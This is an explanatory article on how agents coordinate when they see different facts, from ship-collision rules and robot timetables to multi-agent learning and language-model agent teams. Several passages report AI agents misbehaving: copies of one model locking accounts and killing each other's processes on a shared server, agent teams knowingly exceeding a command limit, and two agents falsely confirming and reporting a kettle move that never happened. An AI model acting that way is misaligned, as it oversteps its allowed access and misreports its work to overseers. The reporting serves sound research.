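Experts can disagree about which rule applies to an encounter, even when they have years to study it. In February 2015, the container ship Ever Smart was leaving the port of Jebel Ali in the United Arab Emirates when it collided with the tanker Alexandra 1, which was waiting outside the channel to pick up a pilot. Ever Smart had been on Alexandra 1's starboard side, so if the crossing rule applied, the tanker had to keep clear.

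The High Court in London and the Court of Appeal held that the crossing rule did not apply, because Ever Smart was in a narrow channel, which has its own rule, and Alexandra 1 was moving slowly without a steady course. In *Evergreen Marine (UK) Limited v Nautical Challenge Ltd* (2021), the UK Supreme Court disagreed on both points. It held that the channel rule displaces the crossing rule only once an incoming ship is on its final approach to the entrance, and that two moving ships can be crossing even if the one that has to give way is not on a steady course.

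All three courts worked from the same findings about how the ships had moved. Their disagreement was about the rule, so better sensors would not have settled it. None of the doubt clauses covers the boundary between the crossing rule and the channel rule.

Weber and colleagues conclude that autonomous ships need common standards so that their programs apply the COLREGs in the same way. In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a code for autonomous ships, according to DNV's *IMO MSC 111*. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) reports that the code took effect on July 1 but is not yet mandatory, and gCaptain notes that it currently applies to cargo ships.

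IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* gives July 1, 2030 as the latest expected date for adopting a mandatory version of the code, which would enter into force in 2032. Before then, the IMO plans a trial phase to gather experience, and it scheduled work on the framework for that phase in December 2026. DNV describes the code as goal-based. Such codes generally set the results a design must achieve and leave the method open, so two ships could satisfy the same code while using different safety zones.

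### Using the same devices in other rules

Designers can use the devices in the COLREGs for other agents too, including the robots at the one-lane bridge, but each device has a drawback.

The first is to make one side allow for the doubt, as Rule 13 does. At the bridge, eastbound robots could follow their own clocks, while westbound robots allowed for the full 2-second clock difference at both ends of their slot. In a one-minute slot, eastbound robots could then enter for 50 seconds and westbound robots for 46, instead of 48 seconds each with an equal guard interval. The total is the same, but the westbound robots lose all 4 seconds. The allowance must also cover both sides' errors. If the clocks differed by 3 seconds, a westbound robot could be certain it was safe to enter and still meet an eastbound one.

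A rule can also make the safe action the same under both readings, as it is when Q approaches from P's port side. If the river level decides which direction may cross, two robots with slightly different readings can collide. Giving eastbound robots priority at every level would make a wrong reading harmless, but would lose whatever benefit came from favouring westbound robots at high water. Sometimes no action is safe under both readings, as with the ship that had shallow water to starboard.

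A designer can also set different thresholds for switching a rule on and off. The bridge might close when the river rises above 40 centimetres and reopen only when it falls below 37. A robot whose readings vary by a centimetre would then not keep reversing its decision, as AIM did about the tanker. Rule 13 has a similar effect, because an overtaking ship must keep clear until it is well past, even if its bearing changes to that of a crossing ship. Hansen and colleagues plan to extend their method in a similar way, so that a head-on encounter cannot be reclassified as a crossing without further evidence.

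Separated thresholds keep the bridge closed for longer and can prolong a disagreement. Suppose W's sensor reads 1 centimetre too high and E's reads 1 centimetre too low. The river peaks at 40, so W reads 41 and treats the bridge as closed, while E reads 39 and treats it as open. When the river falls to 38, W reads 39 and still treats the bridge as closed. With a single threshold of 40, both robots would treat it as open at this level. The disagreement only delays W if the rule closes the bridge, but it could cause a collision if the rule gave the bridge to a different direction in each state. The robots could avoid the disagreement by sharing one record of whether the bridge is open, but they would then have to communicate.

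The last device is a duty to act when the other agent does not, whatever the ordinary rule says. It is the only one of the four that can help an agent that is confidently wrong, because the agent responds to what it sees the other doing. But it works only if there is enough time. P and Q have several minutes, while the robots at the bridge cannot see each other in time to stop. The robots would need better sensors or a lower speed limit. The duty must also begin early enough to prevent a collision, but not so early that agents stop holding course while others still depend on it, as the tanker did in every overtaking test.

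## Whether agents can learn to coordinate from different observations

A designer who cannot work out a good protocol by hand can let the robots learn one. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and reward in the same environment, usually a simulation. A shield can block dangerous actions while they learn, but the agents still have to learn which of the remaining actions work well together when each agent sees something different.

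### The standard model of a team with different views

Researchers usually model such a team as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each time step:

1. The environment is in some state s, and each agent i receives an observation zᵢ, which may reveal only part of s.
2. Each agent chooses an action uᵢ, using only its own past observations and actions.
3. The environment moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, u), where u lists all the agents' actions, and the whole team receives a single reward r(s, u).

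A policy tells an agent what to do after each possible history. The team looks for the set of policies with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for slightly less. Even small problems have too many policies to try one by one. With two possible observations per step, an agent can have 62 observation histories over five steps. If it also has two actions and never chooses between them at random, it has 2⁶² possible policies, or about 4.6 quintillion.

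Learning is easier if the agents can pool what they know, which is simple in a simulator. Many methods therefore use centralised training, in which agents share observations while they learn but must develop policies that each can run alone. Measuring success while the agents are still choosing actions from pooled observations can give badly misleading results.

Suppose two robots, E and W, carry a long beam together. They can take the bridge, which is open on half of all days, or a longer road. A green light shows when the bridge is open, and each robot has a 75% chance of noticing it, independently of the other. The team earns 10 points for crossing the open bridge together and 4 for taking the road together. It loses 20 if the robots go different ways or enter a closed bridge.

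| How the robots choose | Average on open days | Average on closed days | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both take the bridge if either has noticed the light | 9.6 | 4 | 6.8 |
| Each takes the bridge if it has noticed the light itself | −1.6 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Both always take the road | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In a simulator that pools their observations, the robots learn to take the bridge whenever either has noticed the light, and they score 6.8. If the designer then gives each robot the same rule but only its own observations, they go different ways on 37.5% of open days and the score falls to 1.2. No pair of policies based only on each robot's own observations beats always taking the road, so both robots should ignore the light. Schroeder de Witt, Foerster and colleagues (2018) point out in *Multi-Agent Common Knowledge Reinforcement Learning* that agents often have to disregard useful information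 because acting on it would make them less predictable to their teammates.

The policies with the highest reward may also break the rule. If the penalty for going different ways were less than 5 points, the robots would earn the most if each followed the light it saw, even though they would then split up on 37.5% of open days. A designer who wants joint compliance has to set the penalty high enough or prevent the violation in some other way.

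### Acting together on what everyone can see

E and W could use the bridge safely on days when it was common knowledge between them that both had seen the light. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues built a learning method, MACKRL, that uses this kind of common knowledge to coordinate agents. The agents must know how far each of them can see. If A and B are within each other's range, everything that both can see is common knowledge between them. If C has a longer range and sees A and B, but they cannot see C, then C shares no common knowledge with either.

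In general, a group's common knowledge of the objects around it is whatever all its members can see, provided that every member can see every other. Otherwise it is empty. Two agents may therefore share much more than the whole team does, and MACKRL uses this by dividing decisions into three levels:

1. A pair selector divides the team into pairs, using only what is common knowledge in the whole team.
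2. A controller for each pair uses what is common knowledge between those two agents. It either chooses an action for both or leaves the choice to them.
3. An agent with a free choice acts on everything it has seen itself.

The agents send no messages. Each runs the same selector and pair controller on the same input, so they all get the same answer, and a shared random seed makes their random choices match. With the beam, the pair controller could send both robots over the bridge when they stood side by side in front of the light, and otherwise let them take the road. The number of possible pairings grows quickly, reaching 10,395 for 11 agents, but limiting the selector to a random subset reduced performance only modestly.

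Schroeder de Witt and colleagues first tested the method on a one-step game for two agents. A coin toss selected one of two payoff tables. In some rounds, both agents saw the chosen table and knew that the other did too. In the other rounds, whether one agent saw the table was independent of whether the other did. Each agent's overall chance of knowing the table stayed at 75%, so the experiment varied only how much of this knowledge was common.

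More common knowledge did not help agents that learned independently, but agents that used only common knowledge improved steadily as its share rose. MACKRL matched the independent learners when there was no common knowledge and almost always beat both methods when there was some. A learner that pooled both agents' observations set the upper limit on performance.

The researchers then made the signal unreliable by flipping it for each agent separately with probability p. One agent could now believe that the table was common knowledge while the other did not, so they could calculate different probabilities for the same joint choice. Sharing a random number makes them choose differently less often. Suppose A calculates that the controller should choose "left" with probability 0.6, and B calculates 0.7. If both compare their probabilities with the same random number between 0 and 1, they choose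 differently only when it falls between 0.6 and 0.7, which is 10% of the time. With separate random numbers, they would differ 46% of the time.

MACKRL's average reward fell gradually as p rose, which is encouraging for a game. But an average can fall gradually while agents act on conflicting beliefs increasingly often, and each such round could cause a collision at the bridge.

In the video game StarCraft II, teams of three, five and eight units with limited sight fought equal teams controlled by the game. MACKRL won more often than Central-V, the most similar method that doesn't use common knowledge. It also learned faster than QMIX, then the leading method, though both ended with similar win rates. On the five-unit map, the pair controllers learned to leave decisions to individual units when the pair had common knowledge of few enemies, and to choose jointly when it had common knowledge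 of many.

StarCraft units see an object either exactly or not at all. E and W, by contrast, could both see each other and the same river gauge, yet read 39 and 42. Each would then feed the controller a different version of what they supposedly both knew, and neither would have any warning that the versions differed.

### Agents that trained on different versions of the task

MACKRL's agents train together, but robots from different manufacturers may meet for the first time at work. Researchers call the problem of coordinating with unfamiliar partners zero-shot coordination. They usually assume that every agent trained in an identical simulator, which makes the task common knowledge.

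*Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (Anwar, Pandian and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the task is common knowledge and gives each agent its own inaccurate description of it. The agents know in advance only how tasks vary and how inaccurate each agent's description is likely to be. The paper treats the true task as part of the hidden state and each description as a private observation. This produces a larger Dec-POMDP that is common knowledge, so existing training methods apply to it. The method still depends on common knowledge, because the manufacturers have to agree on the larger model.

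In one game, two agents each pull one of three levers. If they pull the same one, they earn its value, which averages 5; otherwise, they lose 2. Each agent sees the values with its own random errors. Suppose the levers are worth 6, 5 and 2. A sees these values, but B sees 4, 7 and 3. A pulls the first lever, B pulls the second, and they lose 2.

In a single round, B cannot find out what A has seen. In a game of 16 rounds, each agent sees the other's previous pull, so B can copy A from the second round on, which earns the pair 88 points in total. If A copied B instead, they would earn 73, and if each copied the other, their pulls would keep differing. They therefore have to learn who should follow whom, which depends on whose information is better.

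Anwar and colleagues compared three kinds of training:

- Agents that trained only with copies of themselves coordinated well with those copies and generally poorly with anyone else.
- Agents that trained with a fixed level of error coordinated well with partners that had the same level. When the levels differed, they did only as well as if both agents had the worse information.
- Agents that trained with many levels of error could exploit the difference. In the 16-round game, an agent with perfect information and one with very poor information did about as well as two with perfect information.

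The third kind of training made almost no difference in the one-round game. It also helped little when only one partner had received it. In another test, agents moved through a grid at different speeds without knowing each other's speed, and even the best-trained pairs did not always coordinate by the end.

### Misreading a shared signal

In an older experiment, agents learned something close to the bridge timetable. Cigler and Faltings (2013), in *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning*, studied agents that share radio channels, each of which can carry only one transmission at a time. In every time slot, all the agents read the same signal, such as a number from a common clock. The number has no meaning at first. Each agent keeps a table that lists a channel, or silence, for each number, and it changes the table as follows:

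- If its transmission collides with another, it switches to silence for that number with a fixed probability.
- If it is silent, it listens to a random channel, and if the channel is free, it claims it for that number.
- Otherwise, it changes nothing.

With accurate signals and feedback, the agents are certain to reach a timetable with no collisions or unused channels. Cigler and Faltings then made each of 32 agents misread the signal at random. The share of successful transmissions dropped noticeably only when agents misread about one signal in ten. Errors about whether a transmission had succeeded did serious damage even at a rate of about one in a hundred, because they also corrupt what the agents learn.

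The agents tolerate misreadings so well because each one transmits for only about one number in 32, so an agent that misreads the signal usually stays silent anyway. By a rough calculation for one channel, if the tables stay fixed and agents misread 1% of signals, about 98% of slots still carry a successful transmission. Half of the lost slots are empty and half have collisions. A radio network can resend the lost data, but at the bridge the collisions would be crashes, occurring in about one slot out of a hundred.

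Cigler and Faltings compare these misreadings to clock drift, but the bridge clocks fail differently. A robot whose clock was always exactly one slot ahead would learn a shifted table and cause no collisions. A clock that is 2 seconds ahead causes problems at the edges of slots. In the experiment, all transmissions start at the same moment, so these problems don't arise.

### Learning to take turns

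Agents can fail to coordinate even when they all see the same thing. In *The Coordination Gap*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested this with a repeated race to a jar of honey. In each round, every agent either steps towards the jar or stays where it is, and two steps are enough to reach it. An agent that arrives alone earns 100 points. If several but not all arrive together, each earns a small fixed amount, and if all arrive together, nobody earns anything. The group does best by taking turns.

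The agents used Q-learning, a basic method that keeps a table of how much reward each action has led to in each situation. To measure how well they took turns, the researchers looked at every run of n consecutive races among n agents. The score for a run is (f/τ)², where f is the number of different agents that reached the jar and τ is the total number of arrivals, with a further reduction for ties. Perfect turn-taking scores 1. If the same agent always wins alone, f is 1 and τ is n, so the score is 1/n². The following results are for agents that could see who had won the previous race:

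| Agents | Learned behaviour | Random moves | One agent always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The trained agents took turns worse than agents that moved at random, at every group size. Ordinary measures of fairness did not reveal this because they rely on long-run totals, which do not show whether agents alternate, tie or win in long streaks. Among the five trained agents, for example, the lowest earner's total was 96% of the highest earner's.

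Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest several causes. An agent that gives way receives its reward only several races later, which makes the reward hard to connect with the decision. The other agents also keep changing their behaviour, and all of them stop experimenting at the same time. Turn-taking improved early in training, while the agents were still experimenting, and then declined as they settled on fixed habits.

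The agents had enough information to do much better. They would take perfect turns if each one moved only when the agent before it in a fixed order had just won. Other agents in the study could see only positions, and they lacked information as well as learning badly. Every race starts from the same positions, so a fixed policy without memory or random choices would produce the same result every time. Papadopoulos and colleagues hold, however, that these agents could also have represented perfect turn-taking.

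The agents also competed for their own rewards, whereas a Dec-POMDP team shares one reward, so some of the failure may come from conflict between the agents. The result applies to simple learners. A neural-network version did no better in a test with three agents, but the study did not test more advanced methods.

### Keeping real vehicles in step

The agents in a Dec-POMDP act in shared time steps, but real robots must create those steps themselves. In *IDEA*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained policies for two small vehicles in simulation and then ran them on real ones. Clock drift, slow sensors, uneven computing speeds and message delays can all cause the vehicles to carry out actions chosen for the same step at different times.

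To address this, they have the vehicles exchange signals before every step. The second vehicle sends a "ready" signal to the first, which acts as coordinator. Once both are ready, the coordinator sends "go" and both carry out their next action. The vehicles still don't act at exactly the same time, because the signal takes time to arrive. If a "go" signal were lost, the coordinator could get at most one step ahead, because it would then have to wait for the other vehicle's next "ready".

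Liu and colleagues compared their method with three others on four navigation tasks, with ten real-world runs per task. With the other methods, the number of steps the two vehicles took to finish differed by 5.6 to 11.5 on average. With theirs, the difference was always zero, as expected when neither vehicle can start a step without the other. Vehicles using their method never collided, while those using the other methods collided in up to 50% of runs on a task.

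One of the tasks resembled the one-lane bridge, with a gate wide enough for only one vehicle. The new method succeeded in nine of ten runs, and each of the other methods succeeded in four. Most of the other methods' failures were timeouts, and only one run ended in a collision.

These results do not show how much the synchronisation contributed, because the new method also corrected each movement as the vehicle made it. With this correction, a 20-centimetre step in the simulator became 19.4 centimetres on the floor, compared with 13 to 15 for the other methods. Waiting for signals made the tasks take longer, and if one vehicle broke down, the other would stop too.

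### Inferring a rule from other agents' behaviour

A newcomer may see every relevant fact and still not know the rule. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can work out a hidden norm by watching a simulated community. The model joins as a newcomer and spends 200 steps in a room such as a café, where it has its own tasks. Whenever anyone breaks the norm, everyone sees a red cross marking the offender. A run counts as a success only if the newcomer then completes new tasks without breaking the norm.

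The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary, so a model cannot simply remember them from its training data. They fall into four families:

- Access norms forbid certain doors, seats or areas.
- Procedure norms govern how or when an agent moves. Five of the 11 depend on a global count of turns, such as "move only on even-numbered turns".
- Coordination norms require agents to queue in a particular shape, so an agent must keep track of where the others are.
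- Allocation norms share out seats, doors and space, often according to who is already there or which group an agent belongs to.

The following success rates are for new tasks in the same room. In the last column, GPT-5.6 Sol knew the norm from the start.

| Family | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 69.4% | 69.4% | 36.1% | 100% |
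| Procedure | 48.5% | 45.5% | 0% | 84.8% |
| Coordination | 66.7% | 20.8% | 37.5% | 91.7% |
| Allocation | 30.3% | 48.5% | 15.2% | 84.8% |
| All | 55.3% | 44.0% | 24.0% | 90.7% |

Norms that depend on other agents are not always the hardest. Opus 5 did almost as well on queues as on forbidden doors, while GPT-5.6 Sol did far worse on queues. The procedure family also includes rules about which way to walk, so its scores do not reflect clock rules alone. Each family's score comes from only 33 to 48 runs, and newer models may do better.

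Clock rules are hard to infer from obedient behaviour. Agents that move only on even-numbered turns also obey another norm in the benchmark, which forbids moving twice in a row. To tell the two norms apart, the newcomer has to watch an agent that moves on every turn. That agent gets a red cross for every second move under the clock rule, but for every move after the first under the ban on consecutive moves. The community always included at least one agent that ignored the norm, so the newcomer had a chance to see such evidence.

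The models made poor use of this evidence. Their beliefs improved most after they broke the norm themselves, less after they saw others break it, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that agents had to stay away from members of other groups. It saw 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without getting a red cross, but it changed its mind only after receiving a red cross itself. Models also invented rules. Of the rules Opus 5 stated at the end, 43% had no basis in the actual norm.

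Li and colleagues also trained a small model on some norms and tested it on other norms from the same families. The best training raised its success rate from 0% to 13.7%, but the model still learned almost nothing from watching others.

All the agents in NormGym share one correct turn counter. A newcomer whose counter was one turn off would learn "odd turns only" while the others followed "even turns only", and it would comply perfectly because its odd turns would be their even turns. It would start breaking the norm if someone corrected its counter or told it the norm in words.

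### Which failures training can remove

A designer can tell whether agents lack information or have learned poorly by comparing their score with the best score possible from their own views. For the robots with the beam, that best score is 4. If they follow the light and score 1.2, better training can raise their score to 4, but not to the 6.8 that pooled observations would allow. For that, the robots need a message, a better view of the light or a different task.

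The late closure order at the bridge is another case of missing information. Training can make W more or less cautious, but it cannot teach W to stop only when there is an order, because W cannot tell whether there is one. The same applies to an agent that misreads a shared signal without noticing, and to the lever agents in their single round. The two real vehicles got the missing information about each other's progress from the "ready" and "go" signals rather than from more training.

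The racing agents that knew the previous winner learned poorly, since they could have taken turns perfectly by following a simple rule based on what they saw. The models in NormGym also had room to improve. On the 25 norms that people tried, the best human participant on each norm succeeded in 88% of cases overall. These participants were not typical, but their results show that the evidence was often sufficient. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 90.7% of cases when it knew the norm, so its failures when it had to infer the norm came mostly from inferring it wrongly rather than from not following it.

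In larger tasks, the best score the agents could reach from their own views is usually unknown, because there are too many policies to check. In the payoff-table game, for example, some of the gap between MACKRL and the learner with pooled observations might come from imperfect learning. A designer can give the agents the fact they seem to lack and retrain them. If they still fail, they have a learning problem, but if they succeed, the designer has to find out whether they could have inferred that fact from what they already saw.

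## Language-model agents when the facts change during the work

An agent built on a language model chooses each step based on its context, which consists of the instructions, notes, messages and tool results the model receives at that moment. The context is the agent's view, so two agents with different contexts can differ about the facts, just as two robots with different sensors can. They also often work on separate copies of the same files. A note stays in the context unchanged after the plan it records has lapsed. The model also has no internal clock. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) points out that a model observes tokens, the pieces of text it reads and writes, but not the time that passes between them.

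### Keeping track of dates and elapsed time

With no date in its context, a model tends to place the present near the end of its training data, as van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* They asked models for the current year and also had them continue phrases such as "In 2024 there", where "was" or "will" shows whether the model treats that year as past. In models trained to follow instructions, both methods gave a year within one year of the training cutoff. Naming a different year in the prompt changed the direct answer in 94.6% of tests, but the year implied by the verbs in only 1.7%.

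A similar split can affect the advice a model gives. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five models on conversations that a user resumes after a long break. In one, Mary has booked a medical check-up for May 6, and the assistant's notes include instructions for her to fast and rest beforehand. She returns on June 5 and asks how to plan her evening. The assistant can look up the date with a clock tool.

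The four models that show their reasoning looked up the date in 157 of the 168 cases where the request didn't include it. Su and colleagues examined 346 responses in which these models had the date and the appointment was in the past. The models noted this in their reasoning in 342 responses, but in 116 of those 342 they still answered as if the appointment were upcoming. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made this mistake in 58 of 87 responses, and the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in none of 84.

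Putting the current date in the request reduced the mistake from 71 to 28 of 118 matched cases. Stating outright that the appointment's date had passed reduced it from 73 to 0 of 123. For a conditional rule, this suggests letting ordinary code compare the clock with the timetable and giving the model the result, such as "your slot is closed". The result has to be worded carefully, though. Of 189 answers that followed such a statement, 102 used words associated with a completed appointment, although nobody had recorded whether Mary went. (The count comes from matching words and includes hedged mentions.)

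An agent also has to judge when information it looked up earlier is too old to use. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, compared the choices of 18 models with those of people in the same situations. On a scale where guessing scores 50%, the best model scored just above 55% without timestamps, and none reached 65% with them. A reminder in the prompt to consider elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped a few of the stronger models, and further training on such cases greatly improved several small ones. In longer conversations, models looked things up more often whether or not they had timestamps, which suggests they judged age partly by the number of messages. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

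Language-model agents also have trouble with real-time deadlines. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), negotiating agents closed nearly every deal when the limit was a number of turns. When the limit was in real time, they often did much better if they could see how much time was left. They would have struggled to work this out themselves. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, models did no better than chance at judging which of two tasks would take them longer when the harder-looking task was not necessarily the slower one.

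### From a new order to new work

Suppose agents A and B are repairing a water network when an authorised update tells them to deliver bottled water instead. A ban on using a protected route stays in force. A receives the update, replies "Understood", and spends its next turn on the repair instead of telling B. B, which is cut off from communication, also carries on with the repair. If both later finish the delivery, a report that lists only "acknowledged" and "completed" won't show that they kept working on the repair after the update was issued.

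Kim, Agichtein and colleagues (2026), in *When the Plan Changes*, use this example to introduce Strategic World, a simulation testbed that records five events separately:

- **Issue:** the official objective changes, but no agent's plan does.
- **Receipt:** the network delivers the notice to an agent.
- **Acknowledgement:** the agent records that it has seen the notice, and its plan stays the same.
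- **Adoption:** the agent replaces the objective in its own plan.
- **Action:** the agent works on the new task.

Passing the notice to a teammate is also a separate action. An agent gets one decision per time step, or tick, so each of these actions delays its other work. The agent sees its own plan and the notices it has received, but never the official objective. After it acts, the simulator shows whether the work progressed, but not whether it was still wanted.

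Kim and colleagues constructed three runs to show what a summary can hide. In each, A receives a revised objective at tick 4 and acknowledges it at tick 5. The runs differ only at tick 6, after which everyone waits.

| Event at tick 6 | Obsolete work after receipt | Obsolete work without receipt | Blocked attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A continues the old task | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, which has received nothing, continues the old task | 0 | 1 | 0 |
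| An agent tries a forbidden shortcut | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All three have the same summary: the team failed, it completed no required tasks, and one agent acknowledged the notice. The evaluator tells them apart by checking whether each agent had received the notice before acting. B complied as far as it could know and needs a better link, which would not help A because A already had the information.

The same thing happened across 36 test cases with scripted agents. One script acknowledged notices but never adopted them or passed them on. Another adopted them but never passed them on. Teams using either script completed 12 cases, with the same results in each of the six types of scenario. But the first script's logs contained 89 instances of agents doing obsolete work after receiving a notice, while the second's contained 375 instances of obsolete work by agents that had received no notice.

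The order of the steps also affects whether a team finishes in time. Teams completed 24 of the 36 cases within 18 ticks when agents acknowledged and adopted a notice before passing it on, and 35 when a script sent copies to everyone first. Doubling the deadline raised the totals to 34 and 36. The two remaining failures involved changes of membership, where the only informed agent can leave before telling anyone.

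### A guard that sends pending notices first

Kim and colleagues also tested a small language model, qwen3:4b-instruct. Three agents using this model could not finish the work even when the objective never changed, so their failures after a revision are weak evidence about the effects of revisions. The model acknowledged, adopted or forwarded a notice correctly whenever the prompt asked for only that step. When it had to do all three steps in order, it acknowledged the same notice three times.

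They then built an assisted version, in which software showed the model its remaining tasks and removed options that could not help, such as finished work or work that a new order had replaced. Teams with this help completed tasks with fixed objectives. In a trial where the objective was revised, the team also succeeded, but the trace showed an agent starting on its own deliveries before it had notified both teammates.

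This led to the guard. It keeps a list of teammates that the agent still has to notify and holds back the agent's own work until the list is empty. The model still has to choose to send each notice. Kim and colleagues fixed the design and then tested it in four new settings, each with one language-model agent and two scripted teammates:

| Help given to the model | Settings completed | Agents that received the notice | Required work done |
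|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted version alone | 1 of 4 | 9 of 12 | 33 of 39 units |
| With a general reminder to coordinate | 0 of 4 | 11 of 12 | 31 of 39 units |
| With advice about routes | 0 of 4 | 11 of 12 | 33 of 39 units |
| With the guard | 4 of 4 | 12 of 12 | 39 of 39 units |

The reminder got the notice to more agents but did not help the team finish, probably because some notices arrived too late. In one setting, the assisted version without the guard sent its first notice at tick 8, but one teammate had still received nothing when the run ended at tick 18. With the guard, the first notice went out at tick 9, and both teammates had the notice by tick 12.

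Four designed settings with one small model are too few to estimate how reliable the guard is, and they do not show how a team of only language models would perform. The guard also relies on the testbed's network never losing a message it has accepted. On a network that can lose messages, an agent could empty its list while a teammate still had not been informed.

### Separate workspaces

Coding agents usually work on their own copies of a program and combine the changes at the end. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well pairs of agents do this on 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Each agent had to add a different feature, and the two features were always compatible but affected overlapping code. In one task, the first agent changed how a program saves images so that they could be edited, while the second added backups to the same process.

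Each agent worked in an isolated container and saw only its own assignment, but could message its partner at any time. A pair succeeded if its changes could be merged and the result passed the tests for both features. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent adding both features. Messaging reduced merge conflicts but did not raise the success rate.

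Khatua and colleagues found three recurring problems. Agents often sent vague, late or inaccurate messages. They broke promises about what they would change. They also misjudged what their partners knew or planned, and overwrote work because they believed it would merge cleanly. Missing information explains only some of these problems, since an agent that breaks its promise knows what it promised.

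Newer models merge their work more reliably. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of up to 80 agents that spent 12 hours building a game. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most proposed changes were never merged into the shared program. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Of the five models tested, only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with substantial work on shared files.

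Anthropic also put three copies of one model on the same server and told each to rewrite the same program in a different language. The copies, which initially didn't know about one another, assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, so they locked accounts and shut down one another's processes. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all. The agents' goals also conflicted, so telling them about one another at the start would not have removed the problem.

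### Talking about objects that neither agent has seen

Conversation can fill gaps in what each agent has seen, but it can also spread errors. In *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026) gave household tasks to a simulated robot and a simulated humanoid that started in different rooms. Each agent kept a private map of the rooms and objects it had seen. The main tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is several generations old.

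Without messages, the two agents chose the same action in 94.1% of the moments when both were choosing, often duplicating each other's work. With messages, this fell to 1.5%, but the share of tasks they completed also fell, from 70.6% to 52.9%. Success also fell by 37 percentage points with Claude 3.5 Haiku and by 5 with Mistral Large. Sending a message used up a turn, but when messages were made free, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sent more than three times as many and completed only 41.2% of the tasks.

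Much of the trouble came from what the messages contained. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür checked every object or place that an agent named by its exact label in the simulator. In the standard version with messages, the agents made 511 such mentions:

| Who had seen it | Mentions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neither agent | 337 | 66% |
| Both agents | 110 | 22% |
| Only the sender | 59 | 12% |
| Only the receiver | 5 | 1% |

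Only the 59 mentions of things that the sender alone had seen gave the partner new and reliable information. Some of the 337 may have been sensible guesses about objects named in the instructions, but the partner could not tell a guess from an observation.

In one run, the agents had to move a kettle, a lamp and a backpack to the entryway and then to the dining room, but the simulation never contained a kettle. The robot immediately announced that it had moved the kettle, and the humanoid confirmed it. When the robot then reported that it could not find the kettle, the humanoid told it that step was already done. They agreed to skip the lamp and the backpack, and at the end the humanoid reported that it was placing the kettle on a chair. The agents had agreed on a false account of the facts, as robots can when they vote on faulty sensor readings. They completed none of the task, while a pair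 that exchanged no messages had completed 83% of it.

Groups of newer models can still fail to use facts that only one member knows. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options. The facts all four agents shared favoured the wrong option, while the decisive evidence was split among individuals. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

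### A missing fact and a limit that nobody enforces

*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) separates failures caused by missing facts from failures that occur even when agents have the facts. In one experiment, OpenAI's gpt-6-sol was given a log in which three teams made, reversed and restored changes to a shared setting, and had to name the current version. It solved all 40 tasks when it could see the last event. When that event was hidden, three answers were equally possible, and the model got between 12 and 17 right. Guessing would get about 13. Longer reasoning, a second agent that checked the answer and a vote over five attempts made no significant difference. Adding one sentence that named the current version brought the score back to 40.

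A model may also make an assumption about information it lacks. In a follow-up with 80 tasks, Claude Haiku 5.5 almost always answered as if the hidden event had changed nothing. W made the same assumption at the bridge when it had heard no closure order.

The other failure concerned a limit on the whole team. A planner, an executor and a verifier, all running gpt-6-sol, had to finish a task from the benchmark TeamBench with at most 20 command runs between them. The agents had a good reason for each run, but none of them was responsible for the total. Ordinary teams broke the limit in all five trials, using between 57 and 72 runs. When the agents could see a live count, the median fell from 70 runs to 29, but four of five teams still exceeded the limit.

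Agents that share a budget can exceed it by accident if two of them see the same remaining amount and both use it. An overshoot of nine runs is hard to explain this way with only three agents. It looks more like the agents had the information and carried on, which resembles A's case in the water network more than B's.

Two changes each stopped the overspending in all five of their trials. In one, the software that ran the commands kept the count and blocked the 21st run. In the other, the executor had its own quota of 14 runs and the verifier had 6. The teams' average progress on the task did not fall in either case. With quotas, the agents don't need a shared count during the work, but one agent cannot use another's leftover runs.

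### One record, version checks and guards

The count that blocks the 21st run is an example of an authoritative record, a single place that holds the current facts and controls which actions take effect. Such a record works only if every relevant action passes through it and it measures what the rule governs. In an earlier trial of Heng's, the record counted something other than the commands the rule limited, and teams used between 22 and 67 of those commands when the limit was 20. Agents must also be able to reach the record. Strategic World assumes that its record of who owns each task stays available even to agents that have lost contact with their teammates, but a real network may not provide this.

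Agents can still act on an old copy of a correct record. Suppose one agent prices the steel for a 1-metre beam, and another then changes the design to 1.2 metres. The order for the old length may break no purchasing rule, so an ordinary check will let it through. A version check prevents this in three steps:

1. Every entry in the record has a version number, which rises whenever the entry changes.
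2. A proposed action lists every entry it relied on, with its version.
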